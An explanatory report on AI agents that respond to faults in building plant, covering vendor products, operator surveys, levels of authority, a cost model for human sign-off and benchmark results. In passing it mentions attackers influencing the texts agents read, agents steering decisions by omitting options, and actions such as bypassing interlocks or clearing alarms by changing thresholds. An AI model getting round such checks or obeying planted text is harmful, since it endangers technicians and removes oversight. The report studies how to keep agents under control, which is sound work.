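# AI agents in critical building operations: which incident responses can be delegated and which need human sign-off

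## What happens in a building incident, and what would an AI agent do in it?

Large buildings depend on chillers, boilers, pumps, fans, switchgear, standby generators, water tanks and lifts. Automatic controls have run much of this equipment for decades, and people step in when something breaks. In 2026 several companies began selling AI agents for the work those people do. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to read information, choose steps and carry them out through tools. In a building, the tools can include equipment controls and work orders.

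An owner who buys such an agent has to decide which responses to a fault it may carry out alone and which need sign-off, meaning an authorised person approves the specific action beforehand. Responding to a fault involves a series of quite different jobs, as an ordinary breakdown shows.

### A chiller trips at 2 a.m.

A chiller is a refrigeration machine that cools water. Pumps send the water around the building to racks of servers or to air-handling units, which blow air across cold coils. If the refrigerant pressure in a chiller climbs past its limit at 2 a.m., the chiller's own control panel stops the compressor, which engineers call a trip. Nobody has to approve the shutdown, because the limit is an interlock, a fixed rule in hardware or simple logic that blocks an unsafe action whatever any other system commands.

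**Detection.** The panel sends a fault signal to the building management system (BMS), which reads the building's sensors and runs its heating, cooling, ventilation and often other plant. The BMS raises an alarm on a workstation. In a hospital, a shift engineer will probably be at the workstation; in an office block, the alarm goes to a monitoring centre or the on-call person's phone. How much that person can see depends on the connection. Johnson Controls (2026), which sells chillers with factory-fitted connectivity, advertises more than 200 data points per machine and ten times the performance indicators of a standard BMS link. On an older link, the engineer may get only a general fault signal and two water temperatures.

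The BMS and the chiller panel are both part of operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. OT and IT have usually had separate staff, as NVIDIA (2026) notes of data centres. OT also has its own security rules, including guidance on AI from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners.

**Triage.** One trip usually sets off several alarms. As the chilled water warms, air-handling units miss their target temperatures, and then room sensors raise alarms too. Somebody has to recognise that thirty alarms have one cause and judge how long the building can wait, which may be until morning for an empty office but not for an operating theatre or a hall full of servers. Noda, a Washington company that sells agents for this work, considers triage the bottleneck. In *Agentic AI for Building Operations* (2026), it writes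 that owners who switch on fault-detection software across a portfolio typically get hundreds of faults at once, and the effort then stalls because they lack an experienced person to sort them.

**Diagnosis.** High pressure can come from a failed cooling-tower fan, a closed valve, fouled tubes or a bad sensor. The engineer checks trend graphs in the BMS, the manufacturer's manual and records of earlier jobs. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of language models in this field, describes building maintenance as heavily dependent on documents that are rarely linked to one another. The documents are often poor as well. In *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, Zhou and Patel (2026) used data from 11 real chillers and found that staff had typed the work orders by hand, without labels, and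 that the entries were full of jargon and sometimes incomplete. They had to devise 137 failure and maintenance codes before they could analyse the history properly. Fault-detection software can narrow the search. NIST, the US standards institute, is developing a data logger to bring near-real-time fault detection to occupied buildings, with the owner deciding when, or whether, a repair is worth the money.

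**Decision.** The duty engineer can reset the chiller and try again, start the standby machine, raise a temperature setpoint (the target value a controller is set to hold) to reduce the load, call a refrigeration contractor, or wait until seven. A facility manager may have to agree if the choice costs money or leaves tenants too warm.

**Physical action.** An operator can carry out some of these options with a click at the BMS workstation, which opens valves and starts the pumps and compressor of the standby chiller. Other options require someone at the equipment. Many safety trips lock the machine out until a person resets it at the panel, and a technician has to replace a failed fan motor.

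**Checking and restoration.** The engineer watches the water temperature fall and the pressure hold for a while before calling the problem solved, because a status of "running" is weak evidence of a fix. After the repair, someone must also undo the temporary changes, which are easily forgotten: the swapped order of duty and standby chillers, the silenced alarms, and the setpoint raised at 2.20 a.m.

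**Record.** The incident ends in the computerized maintenance management system (CMMS), a database where staff assign, track and close work orders for faults. Facilio, which sells one, describes these databases as systems of record that wait for a person to trigger each step. In July Facilio (2026) added a feature that compares work orders marked as finished with photos, time on site and checklists, and flags suspect ones before sign-off. The need for such a feature suggests that staff sometimes close jobs before the work is done. Careless entries also become bad evidence for later diagnoses.

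### Fixed logic, learned controllers and language-model agents

Automation already takes several of these steps, and it comes in three forms that product literature tends to run together.

Fixed logic operates equipment throughout a building without waiting for human approval. A protective relay opens a circuit breaker when the current passes a limit. A transfer switch moves critical loads to a generator when the mains supply fails. A fire alarm panel sounds the alarm when a detector signals. The fire alarm and the emergency power supply are life-safety systems, equipment whose failure can directly kill occupants, and waiting for approval would defeat their purpose. Newer equipment also uses fixed rules. NVIDIA supplies preconfigured policies for leaks in liquid-cooled data centres, which apply at the scale of a device, a rack, a row, a room or a building. The response can include stopping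 computing jobs, isolating machines, and having the BMS operate power circuits and cooling valves, depending on where the leak is and how many devices it affects. In a sense, people did approve all these responses, because they chose and tested the rules before the first incident, and that approval covers every later one.

Learned controllers adjust setpoints from patterns in data. Google cools data centres with one, and Phaidra (2026) sells another. A conventional controller corrects only after the coolant temperature changes, a lag that Phaidra puts at three to five minutes. Phaidra's controller, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a score), reads the electrical power going into the racks and sends a new setpoint to the cooling unit before the heat has fully reached the coolant. Phaidra says that this cuts the delay to under ten seconds and, in live tests, reduces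 temperature overshoots by 75% to 80% compared with well-tuned conventional control. These are vendor results from joint trials with its partners. Phaidra calls the product an agent, but it outputs a setpoint, which an engineer can keep between a minimum and a maximum.

Language-model agents work on text as well as numbers. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings* (2025) distinguishes them from rule-based software by their ability to interpret a vague request, break it into tasks, call functions such as data queries or simulations, and turn the results into a plan. Zhou and Patel's agent runs in a loop of thought, action and observation, where the action is program code that the model writes for the task at hand. The agent goes no further than recommending work orders to a facility manager or engineer.

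An agent of this type with permission to act on the night of the trip might respond much as a good engineer would. It might group the alarms under one cause, pull up the pressure trend and the manual's fault table, and find a technician's note from August about a noisy tower fan. It could then start the standby chiller, raise the setpoint on the empty floors, book a fan contractor for the morning and write the work order.

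Nobody wrote that sequence down beforehand. Engineers can list every response of a relay before they switch it on, and although they can't list every output of a learned controller, they can set limits on it. A language-model agent assembles its steps during the incident, across the BMS, the maintenance database and a contractor's inbox, and relies partly on free text that may be wrong. Neither advance approval nor output limits will cover the whole of such a plan. The agent's results are also less repeatable. Noda concedes in its guide that a single agent given everything about a portfolio gives "unreliable and unrepeatable results". The company therefore splits the reasoning among several narrower agents and leaves fault detection to fixed rules and conventional machine learning.

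So someone has to decide how much authority the agent gets for each action. Gillespie, a security consultant writing on facilities management, similarly argues that agents shift attention from what a system does to what authority it holds. An owner can let the agent only recommend an action, act after sign-off, act unless a person vetoes within a set time, or act and then report. The owner can also bar some actions altogether. The 2026 review of language models in building operations found that the tools have become available faster than evidence about them, and that practitioners have no systematic basis yet for deciding which roles are fit for bounded use in the field and which need more validation.

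### What vendors had put on the market by late 2026

Noda (2026) makes the boldest claim, announcing in a 2 June release a platform that finds problems, fixes them and verifies the financial result "without requiring human intervention". Commercial Observer's *Noda Launches Agentic AI for Commercial Building Operations* gives the company's self-reported figures: a portfolio of 1,200 buildings, 80% of manual workflows eliminated, and a 40% cut in the time from spotting an issue to resolving it. The chief executive also told the outlet that the technology had been only about 32% accurate a year earlier, but did not define accuracy.

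Noda's own material supports a narrower claim. In its launch post, *Agentic AI for Commercial Building Operations Is Here*, Noda limits independent action to cases where a fix "can be made autonomously" and otherwise assigns an engineer. In the post's example, a chiller drifts out of specification, and the agent initiates and drives a corrective work order. By September, the company's guide stated that two-way control of equipment is off by default and that a person reviews the output before anything happens in a building. In the 2 a.m. trip, a standard Noda installation would therefore diagnose the fault and prepare the work, but would not start the standby chiller. An owner may be able to widen that access, but Noda has not published the number of buildings where an owner has done so.

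In October, Honeywell Technologies launched Forge Cognition, which pairs agents with a digital twin, a live simulation of the facility. Honeywell Technologies (2026) describes one agent, built on NVIDIA's open language models, that classifies BMS alarms and improves with operators' feedback, which is triage as defined above. Customers can run the platform in manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode and override it at any time. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) lists six pilot sites, including a hotel in Dubai, a shopping mall in Singapore and NVIDIA's Voyager campus, but not which mode any of them uses. Honeywell has equipment at more than 300,000 sites, so the rollout is at a very early stage. In November, Honeywell Technologies (2026) announced its next product, EBI One, a control platform that draws on Forge Cognition to inform operators' actions and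 help them with alarms.

Facilio reports full autonomy for a much narrower job. It says agents now run one customer support line without staff at a large facilities company in the United Arab Emirates, where they answer queries, create service requests and move them along, keep customers informed, and pass exceptions to supervisors. On the scale of authority, this is act and report for all but the exceptions. Facilio doesn't mention the agents controlling building equipment, but they could still delay a repair by filing a request under the wrong priority.

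Other vendors require human approval even for paperwork. BuildOps (2026) offers agents that chase stalled jobs and draft quotes and invoices for maintenance contractors, but someone must approve whatever an agent writes, with one click, before it reaches a customer. Many buildings are not candidates for AI agents at all because they lack even basic smart technology. An opinion piece in Commercial Observer, *How to Turn Facilities Managers Into Advocates for Autonomous Buildings* (2026), puts their share of commercial floor space at 80%, but it gives no source, so the figure is at best a rough indication.

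### What operators say they would allow

The best figures on what buyers would let AI do come from data centres, whose operators have more instruments and more to lose than most. Each spring the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, surveys their owners and operators. One question is which operational decisions they would let AI make, assuming adequate training on historical data. In *Uptime’s 15th Annual Global Data Center Survey Results* (2025), most would accept AI for analysing sensor data and predicting maintenance, but not for controlling equipment or changing configurations. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) gives the percentages for 2025 and 2026.

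| Decision operators would allow AI to make | 2025 (630 respondents) | 2026 (613 respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data and alarm analytics | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance tasks | 70% | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Staffing and shift arrangements | 21% | 24% |
| Configuration changes | 14% | 16% |
| None | 6% | 9% |

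When the survey answers are matched to the steps of the chiller incident, support is high for detection and triage but much lower for the physical action. Only 31% would allow that action, which Donnellan and colleagues describe as setting parameters within pre-defined ranges. More than two-thirds of respondents therefore withheld permission even for the kind of bounded adjustment that Phaidra sells.

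Donnellan and colleagues read the 2026 figures as a decline in trust across most uses. They may be right, but two samples of about 600 can differ by four or five points by chance, and no figure in the table changed by more than that. The order of the uses is a more reliable result, and it was the same in both years. The change was clearer in a separate question about benefits, where the share of operators who expect AI to lower the risk of human error fell 11 points to 40%.

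Respondents may also have been thinking of different kinds of AI, such as a cooling controller or a chatbot, because Uptime did not specify a type. Donnellan and colleagues suspect that many based their answers on reports about consumer chatbots, and expect the answers to change a good deal as operators try specialist tools.

In IT operations, where agents have been at work longer, practice seems to be shifting toward autonomous action. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* (2026) reports analyst Bob Laliberte's May survey of 330 IT professionals on how they use AI in networking decisions. In that survey, 28.5% said AI takes autonomous actions, compared with roughly 20% in his earlier surveys. The largest group, 60%, had AI recommend a step and a person trigger the automation that carried it out.

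## What decides whether an action can be delegated?

Uptime's survey had a single answer for controlling equipment, whether that meant raising the setpoint in an empty meeting room or starting a pump while a fitter has a hand on its shaft. An operator could sensibly let an agent change the setpoint but not start the pump. Permissions for a whole job, such as cooling faults, or a whole system, such as the BMS, are too broad in the same way. Owners do better to grant authority for one action at a time and specify the conditions under which it holds.

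### The action in its context

Papers on software security and on network and IT operations also support deciding autonomy action by action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI in software security, argues that a single phase of work contains actions suited to every level of autonomy. Under its scheme, an agent may disconnect a live server on its own if automatic restoration exists and has been tested. Otherwise a person must approve. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, warn against treating a log query, a configuration change and a rollback as equivalent because an agent performs all of them by calling a tool. In a building, one BMS login may let an agent read a pressure trend, change a setpoint and restart a chiller, so access to the login should not determine which of these the agent may do without approval.

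The risk of a command also depends on the state of the plant. Starting pump 2 is routine when pump 1 has failed and pump 2 is on standby, but it can wreck a seal if a downstream valve is closed, or sever someone's hand if the coupling guard is off. The permission therefore has to require that pump 1 is stopped, the valve is open and nobody is at the machine. The resulting list of permissions is long, but an engineer can check each entry.

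Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, gives good reason not to let an agent judge for itself when to ask for approval. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios about office tasks such as handling files, calendars and purchases. Most come in pairs that differ in one feature, such as whether a file is moved to the recycle bin or permanently deleted. All ten models tested stopped to ask less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The three human annotators were unanimous on only 79 scenarios, so their judgment was not a firm standard either. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit written rules, however, they made the right decision at least 97% of the time. None of the tasks involved a building, but the result supports having the owner write rules in advance and using software outside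 the agent to enforce them.

### Six properties that matter

The first consideration is the worst damage a wrong action could credibly do, which may be far greater than the damage it usually does. A wrongly raised setpoint means a stuffy afternoon in an office, but cancelled surgeries in an operating theatre.

Reversibility can offset much of that. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* ranks it above every other criterion because it limits the harm an error does. In buildings, though, reversing a command does not always reverse its effect, or not immediately. An agent can restore a setpoint in a second, but the room may take an hour to reach it, and reopening a circuit breaker does not repair a burnt winding.

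Sign-off is possible only if a competent person can review the action before harm occurs. A densely packed server hall that has lost its cooling may leave only minutes. If review would take longer than the time available, the owner can let the agent act within limits or keep it out of the response. Fixed logic is faster than an agent, which weakens the case for using an agent when a response is urgent. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026), a paper on how to write requirements for agents, rules out an agent where a fixed workflow already does the job adequately, as a transfer switch does.

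Sensors must also be able to confirm the result. A flow meter shows that a standby pump is moving water, whereas a "running" status may show only that the starter has closed. Reversibility helps little without this confirmation, because nobody knows that there is anything to reverse. The confirmation must be independent of the agent. A second AI model trained on much the same material is likely to make the same mistakes, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives such a checker no credit, however many copies the owner runs.

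An action that affects several systems is riskier than its name suggests. Stopping a pump that feeds one air-handling unit affects one zone, but stopping a pump that serves a header shared by three chillers can trip all three. The agent has to learn about the header from drawings that may be twenty years out of date.

Finally, someone may be working on the equipment. The BMS may show a stopped machine as available when a technician is inside it. Technicians are supposed to isolate a machine and padlock the isolator, which prevents any remote start. But someone who has only pressed "stop" for a quick look has no such protection, and the work order may not exist yet. Before starting a machine remotely, an agent therefore needs confirmation from a local switch, an interlock or a person on site that nobody is working on it, even if the maintenance log is empty.

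*Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds a criterion from its own field, which is whether an attacker can influence what the agent reads. This matters in buildings too, because agents there read e-mails and technicians' notes, and an attacker who can influence these makes a wrong action more likely.

### Levels of authority

The scale of authority in this reference comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people on the surface controlled underwater vehicles and manipulator arms. Fully autonomous machines weren't yet feasible, so Sheridan and Verplank set out ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto, and at level 7 it acts and then has to inform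 the person. From level 8 upwards the person may never hear of the action. These top levels are unsuitable for building incidents because an operator who doesn't know that a valve has moved will misread the next alarm.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) applied levels of automation separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. After a chiller trip, an agent could therefore gather trends and group alarms without approval but need approval to restart the chiller. Parasuraman and colleagues judged a proposed level first by its effect on people, including workload, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its errors.

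Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) criticize the scale in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. They point out that the title of the 1978 table restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole activities. That objection supports granting authority action by action. They also doubt that a higher number always means more power for the machine. If an agent offers the duty engineer three options and leaves out "wait until morning", it has influenced the outcome without operating any equipment. "Recommend only" therefore still carries risk, particularly when the engineer has no other way to see the plant's condition.

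In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer and colleagues use a newer scale for heating and cooling, sorting 66 studies by who is responsible for the physical result. The model may advise while a person decides, produce output such as code or parameters that a person reviews before use, or issue commands without approval. They divide unapproved commands into low risk (comfort setpoints, occupancy flags) and high risk (equipment sequencing, emergency ventilation, emergency boiler shutdown). They place four studies in the low-risk group and none in the high-risk group. A single reviewer did the sorting, and the search covered only peer-reviewed papers indexed by March 2026, so it leaves out commercial installations.

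| Level of authority | Example | Level in the 1978 scale | Closest category in Neubauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend only | Suggest a cause for a chiller trip | 2 to 4 | Model advises, person decides |
| Act after sign-off | Close a valve on a shared water main | 5 | Model generates, person reviews |
| Act unless vetoed in time | Raise the setpoint on floors thought to be empty | 6 | None |
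| Act and report | Start a standby pump | 7 | Autonomous, low or high risk |
| Barred | Bypass an interlock | Outside the scale | None |

The two autonomous categories in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* involve the same authority and differ only in what is at stake. That works for sorting studies, but an owner has to assess the stakes before choosing how much authority to give an agent. The high-risk category is also very wide, because it includes equipment sequencing, which covers both starting a standby pump and restarting a chiller that has tripped twice for no known reason. The caution behind the category is still sound, because the reviewed prototypes lacked the hard limits and fallback controllers that would contain a mistake.

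Letting an agent act unless someone vetoes it is the level most likely to provide less oversight than expected. It treats silence as consent, which is reasonable when someone is at the control room desk. But if the notice goes unread on a phone at 2 a.m., the result is the same as letting the agent act and report afterwards, except for a ten-minute delay.

Some actions belong outside the scale because they change the controls on the agent itself. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* always leaves it to people to widen an agent's limits, disable a control or accept the remaining risk. In a building, the equivalents include overriding an interlock and changing an alarm threshold to clear an alarm.

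### When does sign-off pay for itself?

Sign-off prevents some errors and costs time, so an owner can compare the two. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, made a similar comparison to decide whether a person or a machine should detect a failure. Their method weighs misses and false alarms by their costs and by how common failures are. As Parasuraman and Byrne (2002), in *Automation and Human Performance in Aviation*, note, it counted only the accuracy of a response and left out its speed. In an incident speed is often the whole point, so the rule below includes a cost of delay. It treats the reviewer as a detector of bad actions and uses seven quantities:

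- q, the chance that the agent's action is wrong
- L, the loss if a wrong action goes ahead
- s, the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action
- D, the cost of the delay
- r, the chance that the reviewer blocks a right action
- B, the loss from that block
- k, the cost of the review itself

If the agent acts alone, its errors cost q × L on average. With sign-off, the errors that slip past the reviewer still cost q × (1 − s) × L. The owner also pays D and k every time, and loses (1 − q) × r × B on average through right actions that the reviewer blocks. Subtracting one total from the other shows that sign-off pays when

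q × s × L > D + (1 − q) × r × B + k

The left side is the loss that review prevents, and the right side is the burden that review adds. L depends on the action's worst consequence, and it is lower when the action can be reversed quickly and the reversal confirmed. D depends on how much time there is before harm occurs. Actions that affect many systems have a higher L and usually a higher q.

Two invented cases show how much the answer can vary. In both, the agent is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer catches 60% of its errors, and r and k are zero.

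In the first, a duty pump has failed and the agent proposes to start the standby. A wrong start would cost $2,000 in damage, and waiting for a reply costs $1,000. Review saves only 0.02 × 0.6 × $2,000, or $24, and even a perfect reviewer could save only $40. The agent should start the standby and report it, provided nobody can be working on that pump.

In the second case, a protective relay has disconnected a transformer and the agent proposes to switch it back on. If the relay tripped because of an internal fault, re-energising could destroy the transformer, so L is $2 million. The delay costs $5,000. Review now saves an average of $24,000 per action, so sign-off is clearly worth having. Errors that the reviewer misses still cause an average loss of $16,000 per action, so an electrical test before switching may be worth more than a second sign-off.

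Setting r to zero is optimistic because it assumes the reviewer never refuses a sound request. If the reviewer wrongly refuses one sound request in ten to re-energise the transformer, and each refusal prolongs the outage at a cost of $200,000, review costs another $19,600 on average. This brings the total to $24,600, slightly more than the saving. An overcautious reviewer can therefore cancel out the benefit of sign-off, though the better remedy is probably to give the reviewer more information.

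Context can also reverse the pump result. On a Sunday in an empty office, the delay might cost $5. Review would then save $24, so sign-off is worthwhile if the reviewer's time costs less than $19. An engineer already at the workstation might cost less than that, but a call-out would not.

Rearranging the rule gives the error rate above which sign-off pays:

q* = (D + k + r × B) / (s × L + r × B)

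With r and k at zero, the threshold is 83% for the original pump case and about 0.4% for the transformer. An owner therefore needs only a rough estimate of the agent's reliability to delegate the pump case, but a very accurate one to delegate the transformer case. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) reaches a rule of the same form by different reasoning. Its rule lets an agent act alone only if the probability that the action meets all the owner's conditions exceeds a threshold, which rises with the action's severity.

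*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) instead models what share of an agent's actions should go without review. In its model, harm per action grows as more actions go unreviewed, because later steps build on earlier mistakes. In one example, where the basic harm per action is a third of the cost of review, the cheapest policy is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed. The model has no term for delay or for errors that a reviewer misses, and it treats actions as interchangeable, so it can't distinguish the pump from the transformer. But it does account for compounding mistakes, which the seven-quantity rule misses because it assesses each action in isolation. An agent that misreads a temperature sensor may raise a setpoint, shut down a chiller that now seems unnecessary and cancel the contractor. Each step might pass the rule on its own, so an owner should also limit how many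 steps an agent can take before someone checks.

### Where the rule is weak

Nobody knows q for rare events. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate is below the transformer threshold, an owner would need about 720 correct responses in a row, and a building may see only a few transformer trips in its lifetime. Pooling cases from many buildings helps, but the transformers and their protection differ. IT operations have far more incidents to learn from, but evaluation there is not much more advanced. Bilal and colleagues found 13 evaluated systems built on language models, and none of the evaluations covered the full chain of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback.

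It is sensible to try a range of values. If q for the transformer is anywhere between 0.1% and 10%, review saves between $1,200 and $120,000, against a cost of $5,000. The rule is inconclusive over that range, so the owner should keep sign-off until better evidence arrives. For the pump, the same range gives a saving of at most $120, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. An average q can also be misleading, because agents are likely to err more in unusual incidents, which are often the expensive ones. A reviewer looking at the same faulty sensor will probably miss the error as well. Later sections cover the measured values of q and s.

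The rule also leaves out errors that repeat across sites. Suppose an owner runs one agent in 1,200 buildings, the size of the portfolio that Noda advertises, and a heatwave prompts the same pump decision in all of them. If errors were independent, about 24 buildings would get a wrong start, costing about $48,000 in total. If the copies of the model are instead all right or all wrong together, there is a 98% chance of no loss and a 2% chance of losing $2.4 million in one afternoon. The average loss is the same, but the owner may be unable to survive a $2.4 million loss or to find 1,200 pump fitters. A cap on how many sites may take the same action within an hour limits this risk better than a reviewer at each site, and it keeps most of the time saving.

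The most serious objection to the rule is that it can let an agent risk a technician's life to avoid a delay. Suppose a wrong start has a one-in-three chance of killing a technician, the owner prices a life at $10 million, and each delay costs a data centre $50,000. With q and s as before, review saves an average of $40,000 and costs $50,000, so under the rule the agent should start the machine without asking. That result is wrong because the rule offsets a risk to the technician with a saving that goes to the owner. Setting a higher price for a life wouldn't fix this, since the same problem would arise at a data centre with costlier delays.

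Safety engineers usually set a limit on the risk of death to any one person, and no saving can justify exceeding it. The choice among arrangements that meet the limit then depends on costs and benefits, though the owner is still expected to reduce the risk further where the expense is reasonable.

Suppose the owner sets the ceiling on risk of death at one in a million per year for each occupant, and the agent takes 50 potentially lethal actions a year. At an error rate of 2%, on average one will be wrong each year, so the chance that a wrong action kills a given occupant has to stay below one in a million. Sign-off that catches 60% of wrong actions (s = 0.6) reduces them from 1 a year to 0.4, a factor of 2.5, but the risk may need to fall by a factor of thousands. For actions that can kill, the protection therefore has to come mainly from interlocks and physical isolation. Where these can't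 bring the risk under the ceiling, the owner should bar the agent from the action, even with sign-off.

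## How reliable are language-model agents at diagnosing faults and choosing a response?

Whether sign-off is worth requiring depends heavily on q, the chance that the agent's action is wrong. No published research reports q for an agent in sustained operation in a building, so estimates have to come from research prototypes, simulated process plants, and tests in industrial maintenance and IT operations.

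### Research on heating and cooling

In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer and colleagues also graded each of their 66 studies, the earliest from 2023, on readiness for use. None was "ready now", which required a tool with a clearly defined job that had worked under human supervision in sustained or repeated routine operation. Three were "near-term", meaning the tool had proved feasible but still needed work such as field validation. The other 63 were "research-only".

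Nine of the 66 studies deal mainly with fault detection and diagnosis. Six of those used historical data from real buildings, but none ran in a live one. Only four studies reached pilot level, a short deployment in a real building with measured results. Two of the four describe the same trial of office temperature control, and both were rated near-term. The only other study with that rating extracts information from the documents of 13 buildings, and members of the review team disclose that they co-wrote it. None of the near-term tools diagnoses faults.

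These grades measure evidence, which can lag well behind ability, so an excellent tool that nobody has piloted would still count as research-only. An owner may learn more from the six recurring failure modes that Neubauer and colleagues describe, because ordinary accuracy scores don't reveal most of them.

The review considers brittle reasoning the most dangerous problem, and its main example is a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They trained GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, further on labelled faults in air-handling units. Its accuracy on a standard set of such faults rose from 29.5% to nearly 100%, and it stayed above 98% on air-handling data from another laboratory, though the model needed separate training for chillers. Yet its account of the cause could be wrong even when its label was right. In a hypothetical case, it might correctly name a stuck cooling valve but cite an unrelated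 fan speed. The label is good enough for a work order but a poor basis for deciding what to shut off, and a model that relies on an incidental pattern will probably fail when the pattern changes. Brittle reasoning also includes instability, as when another system in the review gave different energy-saving recommendations from one run to the next.

Agents can also produce analysis code and building energy models that run without an error message but are wrong. The code may read the wrong sensor or compare against the wrong period, and the model may have the wrong floor areas or operating schedules.

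A fourth problem is an explanation that is coherent and persuasive but false. This matters particularly for sign-off, because the explanation may be most of what the approver sees, and only someone who knows the plant is likely to notice the mistake.

Agents take seconds to minutes to respond, which is fast enough for deciding which chillers to run but too slow for fast damper control. Most of the studies used commercial models that the supplier can update without notice, so a test result may not hold for the version an owner is running a year later.

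### A planner whose proposals are checked

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested a design in which the language model never commands equipment directly. After a fault, it works as follows:

1. Conventional monitoring software detects the fault and identifies it. The language model has no part in this step.
2. A planning agent retrieves the plant's operating states, permitted transitions and limits from a knowledge graph, a database that stores equipment together with the relations between items. The language model then chooses a state to aim for.
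3. An action agent, which also uses a language model, turns that choice into commands, such as which pumps and valves to switch on, or into new setpoints.
4. A simulation of the plant, with the fault included, runs the commands.
5. Fixed rules compare the result with the interlocks, the operating limits and the time allowed for recovery.
6. If the proposal fails, the reason goes back to the language model, which tries again. After a set number of failures, a conventional safety system takes over.

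The companion paper *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler check for plants where recovery only means choosing among fixed operating modes. Software looks up whether the plant can reach the proposed state and whether the named pumps and valves exist. This lookup would accept a lower temperature setpoint even if the cooling valve were already fully open, whereas a simulation would show that the plant cannot reach that setpoint.

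The experiments used two simulated plants. One is a mixing unit with four tanks, a main pump, a bypass pump and on-off valves, where the agent picks a route for the liquid. The other is a chemical reactor with a cooling jacket, where the agent adjusts setpoints for temperature, level and inflow. Most of the faults have close equivalents in a building's chilled-water system. Vyas and colleagues ran each fault ten times with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini from 2024 and GPT-4.1-mini from 2025.

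| Plant | Fault | GPT-4o-mini, successes in 10 | GPT-4.1-mini, successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit | Pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit | Pump degradation | 5 | 10 |
| Mixing unit | Clogged line | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit | Sensor fault | 6 | 10 |
| Mixing unit | Leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Fouling that reduces cooling | 9 | 8 |
| Reactor | Outlet pump degradation | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 4 | 10 |

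All these results include the check. Vyas and colleagues ran no trials without it, but they report how many rejected runs later recovered on the mixing unit, so the check's effect there can be estimated. GPT-4.1-mini never had a proposal rejected on that unit, so the check made no difference to its score. GPT-4o-mini had at least one rejected in about 45 of its 50 fault runs, so only about 5 runs would have been free of errors without the check, compared with the 41 that succeeded with it. (The paper's totals for the mixing unit, 51 out of 60 for GPT-4o-mini and 60 out of 60 for GPT-4.1-mini, appear to include ten fault-free runs per model.) The reactor's recovery rates do not match its success counts, so they cannot be used for a similar estimate.

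The weaker model switched on every pump and valve that the mixing unit needed, but it also switched on extra ones. In the pump degradation runs, 71 of its 184 activations were unnecessary, because it kept starting the degraded main pump as well as the bypass. After the sensor fault, it often switched to the bypass although the main route still worked. In a building, starting a pump unnecessarily can injure a technician.

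Runs averaged 33 to 41 seconds on the mixing unit and 43 to 52 seconds on the reactor. A single call to the language model took two to four seconds, and steps such as retrieval, simulation and checking used most of the rest. A cooling system can usually wait that long for a standby pump, but that is too slow for an electrical fault that a relay has to clear in a fraction of a second.

Perfect scores on so few runs are weak evidence of reliability. At 95% confidence, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%, and fifty out of fifty with one of 6%. The agents also received the diagnosis from the monitoring software, and diagnosis is the hard part of the 2 a.m. chiller trip. The simulated check was unrealistically accurate too, because the tutorial's reactor environment uses the simulated plant as its own test model, so the prediction and the outcome come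 from the same equations. A simulation of a real building would be less accurate, and Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that no simulation can test a response to a fault that nobody has modelled.

### Scores in maintenance and IT operations

IBM's *AssetOpsBench* is the benchmark closest to building work. Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025) spent 18 months with reliability engineers writing its 141 tasks about four chillers and two air-handling units in a real data centre. The agent can draw on 2.3 million sensor readings and 4,200 work orders covering 11 years. It answers questions, makes forecasts and plans maintenance, but does not operate the machines.

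The published scores are out of date. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) reports that the leading model, GPT-4.1 from 2025, completed about 65% of the tasks when a supervising agent called on specialist agents one at a time, and about 38% when the system had to plan all its steps in advance. No model exceeded 70%. Patel and colleagues report more than 90% correct answers, as judged by an expert, on 42 further tasks from a live deployment, but they have not released those tasks. The home-energy agent in *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings* dates from the same period. In a test of 120 requests, it handled device control correctly in 86% of cases and cost estimates in 49%.

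Newer results come from IT operations, where the agents do make changes. IBM's ITBench has 94 scenarios, 42 of them about keeping online services running. A derivative, ITBench-AA, has 59 tasks in which the agent must find the cause of a fault from recorded evidence. Frontier models scored below 50% on it, according to its 2026 launch announcement. *SREGym* (2026) tests agents on 90 tasks on live systems and reports success rates of 38% to 73% for diagnosis and 40% to 79% for repair, depending on the agent and the model.

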